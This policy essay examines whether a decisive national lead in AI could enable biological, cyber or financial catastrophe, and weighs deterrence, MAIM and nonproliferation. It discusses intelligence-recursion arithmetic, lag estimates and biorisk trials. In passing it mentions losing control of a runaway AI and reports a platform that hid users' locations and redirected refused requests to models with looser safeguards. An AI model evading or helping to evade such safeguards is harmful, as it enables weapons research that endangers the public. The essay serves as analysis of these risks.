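# Would a Decisive AI Lead Enable Biological, Cyber or Financial Catastrophe, and Could Deterrence or Nonproliferation Prevent It?

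## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of October 2026. Several AI companies openly aim to build one, and some strategists argue that the first state to have one could design new weapons, disable a rival's power grid or destabilise its markets before anyone could respond. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine's central term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals.

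Experts disagree widely about when AI will outperform humans at nearly all tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2047. Estimates have fallen since, many of them to within a decade. Even so, in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. In July 2025 President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in the foreword to his AI policy, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. A government can want this lead without expecting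 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Dean Ball, who worked on the policy in the White House, told TIME that most people in the administration thought talk of such an explosion was overblown.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI over every rival.
2. The lead lasts long enough for that state to use it.
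3. The state converts the lead into means of mass harm: engineered pathogens, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or attacks on banks, payments and markets.
4. Rivals can neither defend themselves against those means nor retaliate.
5. The leader has reason to use those means, or to threaten to.

If all five hold, everyone else is at the leader's mercy, but the conclusion fails if any one of them is false. If foreign spies erase the lead within a month, the leader has no time to use it. A state that keeps its lead for years but cannot turn software into working weapons has a strong economy and very good advice, but not the means to overpower its rivals. And if the rival's nuclear submarines still work, the leader can do terrible damage but will suffer it too.

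Doubts therefore compound. If a reader gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 33 percent chance. At 60 percent each, it has about an 8 percent chance. These figures are only illustrations, and the premises are not independent. A bigger lead makes each of the next three premises easier to satisfy, so a reader who expects an enormous lead should rate those three higher.

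The fifth premise does not require an attack. A leader could force other states to shut down their AI programmes "either through threat or actual military engagement", as Amadori and colleagues put it, and a government that believed the threat might give way without any casualties. But a government that can still hit back is hard to convince, so a threat depends on the fourth premise almost as much as an attack does.

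Causing a catastrophe is also different from achieving domination. The EA Forum page *Decisive strategic advantage* says that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, because it may require safety from any present or future counterattack. A state could release a pathogen, kill millions and then collapse under the response. That would be a catastrophe even though the fourth premise, that the state could act with impunity, was false. The large nuclear powers can already cause a catastrophe of this kind without AI, so the new element in the argument is impunity.

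A state with a decisive lead may want to use it for conquest, or to stop its rivals before they catch up. American writers usually cast China as the adversary, but a planner in Beijing who reads the Commission's recommendation and Trump's foreword can make the same argument about an American lead, with stronger documentary evidence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Fear of a rival's lead can do harm even if the argument behind it is wrong. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a race rests on the assumptions that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that develops it, and that states are rational and know this. The same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous, because the state that is behind also knows what advantage the winner would gain.

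### Where the argument comes from

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the kind of lead that could produce one a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom chiefly had in mind an advantage held by the machine itself. Later writers applied the term to states, which assumes that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as central to the dominance doctrine.

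The obvious historical comparison is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014). One participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and rebuilding its stockpile while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and might have overrun the rest of Europe. A third thought that American leaders would have refused even a gamble with equal odds of hegemony and destruction. These are forum comments with no archival work behind them, but they identify the right points of disagreement. The United States had the lead, the time and the weapon against the Soviet Union, and the dispute is over the fourth and fifth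 premises. All five premises arguably held against Japan in August 1945, when the United States used the bomb.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument vividly in Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays. He asks the reader to imagine the military advances of the twentieth century happening in less than a decade, with armies going from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth aircraft and precision weapons. He cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but by Aschenbrenner's estimate the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of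 one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead was, and that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of only months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner's comparison supports less than he claims. It shows that a large advantage in fielded equipment wins battles. The coalition had already built its aircraft and guided munitions and trained its crews to use them, so the war doesn't show how quickly a lead in AI would turn into equipment. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. For the claim that the advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents", Aschenbrenner relies on conjecture: sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage launchers, and robot factories that turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down.

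The third text, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), is by Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They treat superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, and they split the advantage it might confer into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue rivals even though their nuclear deterrent survives, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" cancels the nuclear deterrent as well. The route they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

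Many statements of the argument move between the two tiers within a paragraph, but evidence for the lower tier is not evidence for the upper. A claim about crippled power grids, for example, requires only the lower tier.

These texts also give the three kinds of harm unequal attention. Bioweapons and cyberattacks appear in all the recent ones, but attacks on banks and markets are missing from Aschenbrenner's catalogue of weapons, Hendrycks and colleagues' list of superweapons, and Amadori and colleagues' list. The nearest thing in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a remark that a runaway AI might copy North Korea's theft of billions through hacking and cryptocurrency, but stealing money is very different from bringing down a payment system. The financial version of the claim therefore needs a separate argument.

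Critics dispute different premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt the second because at current levels of cybersecurity a developer cannot stop a determined state from stealing its models. They also doubt the third, because work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies makes it look unlikely that an AI lead would quickly become military dominance. The political scientist James Fearon rejects the fourth. In his chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that even a massive lead in AI would leave nuclear powers able to destroy one another.

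### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

The argument above concerns the danger from a great power that leads in AI. Much of the evidence people cite when discussing it concerns two other dangers, which are rogue actors (terrorist groups or small pariah states) that get hold of capable AI, and an AI that nobody controls.

The mismatch is clearest in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss engineered pathogens under the heading of terrorism. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Despite its limited expertise, the cult killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI that could guide such a group step by step through designing and dispersing a pathogen would supply the expertise it lacked. A great power can already employ virologists and hackers by the thousand, so an AI lead would have to give it an attack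 that its rivals cannot trace, stop or answer. A test in which AI helps novices in a laboratory is therefore much better evidence about terrorism than about a leading state. Fearon, who thinks nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, still names the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups as a primary threat.

Rogue actors matter to the choice of response because keeping chips and models out of circulation affects them as well as rival states. Loss of control matters where it changes what a state will do. A rival has as much reason to interfere if it expects the leader to lose control of its AI as if it expects the leader to keep control and exploit it, because Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome threatens the rival's survival. They also warn that the leader's officials could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if they think the alternative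 is defeat.

### Deterrence, compute and weights

Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening harm in return. A shopkeeper uses it when he puts up a sign saying that every thief will be prosecuted. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as when the shopkeeper locks the razors in a glass cabinet. Mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers, is an extreme form of deterrence by punishment. Each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, so neither gains by striking.

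A state can punish an attacker only if it knows who attacked. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a large missile strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay covert. He adds inducement to punishment and denial, meaning that a state can also offer reassurance or rewards that make restraint more attractive than attack. All three depend on what leaders believe. A government may strike first if it believes that its rival is about to neutralise its missiles, even if the rival has no such capability.

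Every proposed response involves two inputs to AI, compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power, supplied by AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. Better methods help, but they cannot make up for a severe shortage of compute. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and chips are physical objects, so governments can hope to count them and block shipments. Model weights are the learned numbers that constitute a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. A thief still needs compute to run stolen weights, but far less than it took to train them, so a theft could end an expensive lead in a day.

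A state can try to deter a rival from using a dangerous AI or from developing one. The threat of nuclear retaliation is meant to deter use. It leaves the rival free to build the AI, and it works only while the state can still retaliate. The threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is meant to deter development. In their account, deterrence acts on intent, while nonproliferation acts on capability.

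Whether a rival should try to deter the development of the leader's AI or only its use depends largely on the fourth premise. If the rival could still retaliate despite that AI, the prospect of retaliation already deters the leader from its worst options, and threatening a data centre adds a risk of war for a smaller gain. If it could not, a threat against use would fail just when the rival needed it. The rival would then have to act during development, while the evidence is still ambiguous and the same chips may be serving ordinary customers. Subnuclear attacks don't fit neatly into either case, because a leader that shut down a rival's payment system might reasonably doubt that the rival would respond with nuclear weapons, even if all the rival's missiles still worked.

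## How large and how lasting a lead would have to be

The dominance argument depends on a lead that is large and lasts long enough to use. Measurable leads in 2026 are a few months long. Proponents argue that such a lead could become decisive mainly through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. On paper, that is the work of a million researchers who never sleep, yet they go on to consider only a tenfold speed-up. Their caution is sensible, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments, and running more copies of the AI does not provide more chips for those experiments. If experiments take a tenth of a project's time and cannot go faster, the project can never run more than ten times faster, even if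 all the thinking becomes instantaneous. If they take half the time, the limit is two, so even a tenfold speed-up is a demanding assumption.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose, for illustration, that AI capability doubles every four months on some scale. A rival four months behind has half the leader's capability, so the lead is a factor of 2. If the leader then automates its research and moves ten times faster, its capability doubles every 12 days, or ten times in four months. The rival, still at the old pace, doubles once in that time and reaches the capability the leader had when the speed-up began. The leader is now ten doublings ahead, a factor of about 1,000. If the rival automates its own research at that point, it follows the leader's path four months behind, and the factor stays at about 1,000 for as long as both keep up the pace.

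In general the factor is 2 raised to the power (speed-up × lag ÷ doubling time). With a doubling time of four months, it comes to:

| Rival's lag | Research at the old pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | about 1,000 |
| 8 months | 4 | 16 | about 1 million |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | about 1 billion |

The bottom right-hand figure is suspect because it requires thirty consecutive doublings, one every 12 days, and no technology has a record like that.

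The example assumes that the speed-up lasts, that the rival does not share it, and that the leader stays in control. If the leader's burst ends after one month because the easy gains have run out, the gap is then a factor of about 10, and it shrinks once the rival has its own burst. A rival that steals or works out the method after one month also faces a gap of about a factor of 10. And Hendrycks and colleagues expect a full-throttle recursion to end in loss of control by default.

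The remaining assumption is that a numerical lead in capability translates into power, but capability has no natural unit. One measure is effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra processing power. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that GPT-4 (2023) had 100,000 to a million times as much of it as GPT-2 (2019). GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer hard questions about science and law. A factor of 1,000 is a little over half of that gap, counted in doublings. That is a very large difference between two products, but whether it would let one state overpower another depends on what the better system can do.

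The rival is also still four months behind despite the speed-up, so the leader has any given capability to itself for four months, however many doublings it achieves in that time.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The argument that AI could greatly speed up technological progress starts with the growth of AI's inputs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that the cost of running a model of a given capability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could increase the "population" of AI workers 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. If AI effort matches human effort and then keeps growing 25-fold a year, Forethought expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

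Forethought also gives reasons to doubt that the trends can hold. It expects the largest training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they reach limits such as electricity supply, and methods to improve another 1,000-fold. Spread over a decade, these gains would multiply to about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold now. Growth in these inputs would therefore slow while the recursion has to speed up, unless automated research finds much better methods than human researchers have.

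Results so far show nothing close to a tenfold speed-up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. Scores rose by about 10 points a year over the first period and 13 over the second. The second period is only eight months long, and points near the top of the index may be harder to gain, but a tenfold acceleration would be hard to miss. The AI developer Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its own research pace.

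None of this rules out recursive self-improvement. People limit the pace of AI research while they still do part of it, so a large jump might come only when AI does all of it. But a state that plans around a tenfold speed-up is relying on a forecast.

A lead might also compound with no recursion at all. For RAND, a policy research organisation, Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing blocs. Call the gap in the quality of their AI *x* and the gap in how widely they use it *z*. Without the constants and the limits on hardware, the core of the model is:

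- yearly change in *x* = *a*·*x* + *b*·*z*
- yearly change in *z* = *c*·*x* + *d*·*z*

When rivals imitate the leader, *a* and *d* are negative, and each gap would shrink on its own. But wide use teaches developers how to improve their systems (*b*), and better systems attract more users (*c*). In this case, both gaps close only if *a*·*d* is larger than *b*·*c*. Suppose that each gap alone would shrink by 10 percent a year, but that each also adds 15 percent of its own size to the other a year. Both gaps then grow by about 5 percent a year.

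Sytsma ran simulations across thousands of combinations of such parameters, because nobody knows the true values. In some simulations, imitation closed the gap between the blocs, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme economic dominance. A follower that intervened early did much better than one that waited, and intervention worked better against the slow accumulation of advantages than against an intelligence explosion.

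The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that both blocs can deploy it reliably. Because it measures income, it shows how a rival could fall hopelessly behind in resources, but not how the richer bloc could disarm that rival. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* goes further and suggests that the leading country could reach a decisive advantage through growth alone, without aggression or breaking norms. However, the argument sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

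### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points.

A lead can look different when measured in months than in points. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's scale. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi looks five months behind. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and left Kimi almost 8 points from the top. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the time a follower takes to match an old model differs from its distance to the current frontier. Epoch's margins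 of error are also wide enough that the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

Other tests give longer lags. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

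The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated that two Chinese models are four to seven months behind on computer attack and defence. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models, including at writing code that exploits software flaws.

The disagreement over method matters a good deal if a recursion ever begins, because in the arithmetic above four months would then give a thousandfold lead and eight months a millionfold lead. Until then, the leads are factors of 2 and 4.

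These figures all compare models that outsiders can use, so they leave out whatever a company or an army runs in secret. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for China, because Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies release some openly. The figures also don't show how a follower would fare if it could no longer learn from the leader. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*, Anthropic attributes part of China's progress to computing power rented abroad and to "distillation", the use of a leading model's outputs to build a cheaper one with similar abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that account. If it is right, though, a leader that kept its recursive self-improvement private would deprive its followers of distillation, one of their main methods, and the lag could grow well beyond what is measured today.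 The follower would then depend on espionage, its own research and the falling amount of compute that a given level of capability requires.

### Power through adoption

Many analysts think a country gains power by using a technology throughout its economy and army, rather than by being months ahead at the frontier, and that the country with the best laboratory need not be the one that does this best. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past industrial revolutions the great power that gained most was the one that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people and organisations change their habits slowly, however fast AI methods improve.

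*Superpowers and AGI* (2026) applies this view to the United States and China. Jacob Stokes wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He assumes AGI will arrive and argues that it would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would need to find specific, valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means, and sometimes that could prove unworkable. He examines five ways in which AGI could shift the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and the political effects of the other four. Loss of control could leave the leader weaker than before. He also warns that AGI may arrive so gradually that no one can say when the first state acquired it.

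Among other things, he recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. China could adopt the same strategy, and if either state could carry it out, the other's lead would be short.

Stokes calls his method "informed speculation" and writes about AGI at roughly human level. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) notes that he distinguishes this from superintelligence. His caution therefore applies directly to the next several years of competition, but only indirectly to the claim that a vastly superhuman system would be decisive.

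China's policy gives the adoption view some support. Participants at an expert meeting summarised by FAS (2026) said that American companies stress frontier breakthroughs, while Beijing's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. China is also investing in robots, and some researchers think that systems that learn from the physical world could offer another route to general intelligence. If they are right, a country could seem behind on language models while moving ahead on this other route.

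The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* lists the assets this approach can draw on. China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Its open models can be useful without being the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

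### Factories, energy and experiments

Those who believe in a decisive lead can reasonably reply to the historical argument that past rates of adoption are a poor guide if AI does the adopting. People had to rewire factories for electricity, but superintelligence might itself rewrite a company's software, redesign its production line and direct robots on the shop floor, without waiting a generation for managers to learn how.

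The reply is convincing for work on computers but much weaker for work that requires physical construction. An imaginary weapons programme might need one year of design and four years of construction and testing. AI that makes design ten times faster would shorten it from five years to about four years and one month. If AI also halved the time for construction and testing, the programme would still take a little over two years. A rival with equal industry that started the same programme four months after the leader would also finish four months after it. The leader might have better designs by then, but it would have no larger lead in finished equipment.

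Anthropic imagines a longer lead in the more favourable of the two 2028 scenarios that Financial Express describes, with democratic countries one to two years ahead of Chinese developers. On the same assumptions, a two-year lead would make the leader the only one with the finished weapon for two years, about as long as the accelerated programme takes. The leader could put a second generation into service as the rival completed its first. Whether a state should try to hold such a lead, and whether any such weapon could get past a rival's nuclear forces, are separate questions.

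A shortage of electricity could offset a lead in AI, because AI and factories both need a great deal of it. A country that was ahead in software but slow to build power stations might have designs that it could not produce in quantity, while a rival with more robots and electricity built somewhat older designs by the thousand. The leading country's advantage in AI would have to be large enough to make up for its weaker industry.

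Experiments would also take time. Forethought expects the greatest acceleration in fields that can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and much less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A superintelligence might need fewer trials than human scientists do because it would choose them better, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow. Similarly, a sensor that finds submarines in a simulation would have to find them at sea before a government would stake its survival on it.

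The adoption argument is weakest for cyberattacks. The attacker needs no new factory and can run its tests on copies of the target's software. The adoption that the attack depends on has already happened, because the target has connected its power grid and banks to computers. A few months with a far better system might therefore be enough, provided that the system can find flaws the defender's own AI has missed.

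Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if the technology became powerful enough to overcome the obstacles of manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Even a government that kept control would have to use its military superiority to make others obey. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that weapons that could disarm an enemy through its networks or make the battlefield fully transparent would leave in place several of the constraints that already keep powerful states from getting the political results they want.

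## Biological attack and what an AI lead would add

A pathogen copies itself after release, so a biological weapon requires much less industrial capacity than a fleet of drones or missile interceptors. This makes biology seem like the fastest way to turn a brief lead in AI into mass casualties. But the weapon is also hard for a state to use, because a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it.

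### Five stages and two kinds of attacker

A biological attack has five stages, and what AI adds at each one depends on who is attacking:

| Stage | What AI adds for a group with no laboratory | What AI adds for a state with laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Finds and explains published knowledge | Lets experts test many more designs, perhaps including new ones |
| Acquisition | Helps with planning, though suppliers may refuse the order | Little, because the state can make or buy what it needs |
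| Production | Gives advice, some of it wrong, to people without practical skill | Speeds up work that skilled staff can already do |
| Delivery | Little so far | Little, because the state already has engineers |
| Protecting its own side | Little, if its members are willing to die | Possibly a great deal, if AI can supply a vaccine or a selective agent |

Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a chain of seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, works less than 1 percent of the time. If AI raised each step to 60 percent, the chain would work about 3 percent of the time, which is more than three times as often but still rare. A state that already gets each step right 95 percent of the time would complete the chain about 70 percent of the time without AI, so even perfect advice could not double its chances.

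A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent matters for terrorism if many people try. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that they will. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he warns that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". David Manheim, a risk researcher interviewed for the same article, says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it. The few who do rarely have the expertise, which AI might supply.

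A great power already has the expertise to make biological weapons, so an AI lead would matter mainly if it helped the state build a weapon it otherwise couldn't, or survive using one.

### What the trials with novices found

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit laboratory in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants any technique or told them which materials to use, and the staff grading the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

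Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). At completion rates this low, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the comparison settles very little. Forecasters had expected far more people to succeed, 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The forecasters included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

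The partial results lean towards AI. People who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the others. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could moderately reduce the chance of success or more than double it. The same statistical model estimated that AI made completing the core sequence of three tasks only 1.3 times as likely, whereas multiplying the 1.4 gain across three tasks would nearly triple the chance. The gain is smaller presumably in part because the people who finish one task are often the people who would have finished the others.

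The effect is much larger for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and programming tasks, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of this test, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices with AI scored 28 percent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, so the novices were lowering the models' scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities by early 2025.

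Little of this knowledge reached the laboratory bench, perhaps because participants lacked tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people learn by practice. Consistent with this explanation, both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But an analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which could also explain the result. The difference matters for forecasts because better models will make fewer mistakes but will not give people manual skill.

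Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best physical evidence is a trial more than a year old. That trial probably understates what a novice could do now. It also leaves out much of what a real attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and never asked anyone to complete a whole project.

Even a perfect repeat of the study with newer models would provide only weak evidence about a state with superintelligence, because the claim about such a state concerns inventions that no expert has yet made. The evidence would be equally weak whether the repeat detected a large effect on novices or no effect.

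### Evidence about experts and states

Anthropic's safety tests use one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and another for novel ones. In its 2026 system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached only the first threshold. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below the threshold for novel weapons.

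An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which 33 biologists with doctorates worked on written plans. Those with AI earned 64 percent of the marks, compared with 37 percent for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The gain was larger than novices showed in the laboratory, but nobody had to carry out the plans, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

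GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* distinguishes two effects of AI agents. They "raise the floor" by letting less experienced people use specialised biological software, and "raise the ceiling" by letting experts test many more designs than before. A state would care mostly about the ceiling, which has risen. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design complete new viruses, 16 of which infected and killed bacteria. This is still a long way from creating a human disease whose spread and severity a government could predict well enough to use it as a weapon.

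Some researchers with state connections already want access to leading models. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In one, someone sought help with a grant application for work that would make a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. An intermediary platform had hidden the user's location and redirected refused requests to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator later regained access under new identities.

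Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the researchers' intentions were benign, because the same studies can serve vaccine development. Anthropic also did not name the countries. The cases therefore show demand for AI in sensitive research, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI brought a weapon closer. According to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* article, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk. The article treats models trained directly on genomes as the larger worry.

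### The problem of blowback

If the leader's AI designed a devastating contagious agent, the leader would still have to protect its own people. It could try to do this with a vaccine or with an agent that harms only the enemy.

To protect its own population, the attacker would need hundreds of millions of vaccine doses before the attack. AI might design the vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and inject it, and that campaign would be hard to hide from foreign intelligence services. If a country of 300 million people protected 90 percent of them, 30 million would remain exposed. A disease that infected half of those and killed one in ten of the infected would kill 1.5 million of the attacker's own citizens. The attacker's allies and trading partners would also be unprotected unless it told them about the plan. And a virus that is spreading through billions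 of people mutates, so a vaccine matched to the original version could lose its effect.

A selective agent looks even less promising. Most human genetic variation, about 85 percent by the usual estimate, lies within populations rather than between them. National borders match genetic differences poorly, and the United States has millions of citizens of Chinese descent. A superintelligence might find a pattern that human scientists have missed, but the leader could not confirm it without tests on people, and evolution could undo the selectivity as the agent spread. A non-contagious agent would avoid that problem, but the leader would have to deliver it to every place it wanted to hit, as with any other weapon.

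Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would overcome these obstacles, but the leader would have to trust a prediction of how a living, evolving agent would behave in billions of people, with no full-scale test and no way to recall it. A government that relied on a faulty missile defence could at least leave the missiles unused. The victim's nuclear forces would also remain intact at first, because people take days or weeks to fall ill. Success would therefore depend on the victim not knowing whom to blame.

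Mirror bacteria, an extreme case of the problem, are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune defences recognise molecules by their shape, so they might fail to respond to these bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and urged researchers not to create them. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the warning when they discuss terrorism, and describe the organisms as very difficult to create.

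AI could shorten that decade, and a leader in AI might be the first to create mirror bacteria. But the bacteria would threaten the leader's own population and harvests along with everyone else's, so it could not use them to dominate other countries. The plausible dangers are an accident, a group that wants to kill indiscriminately, or a regime that threatens to destroy everyone else along with itself.

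### The Soviet programme

The history of the Biological Weapons Convention suggests that states will build weapons that could spread back to their own people. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, helped to administer it, and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

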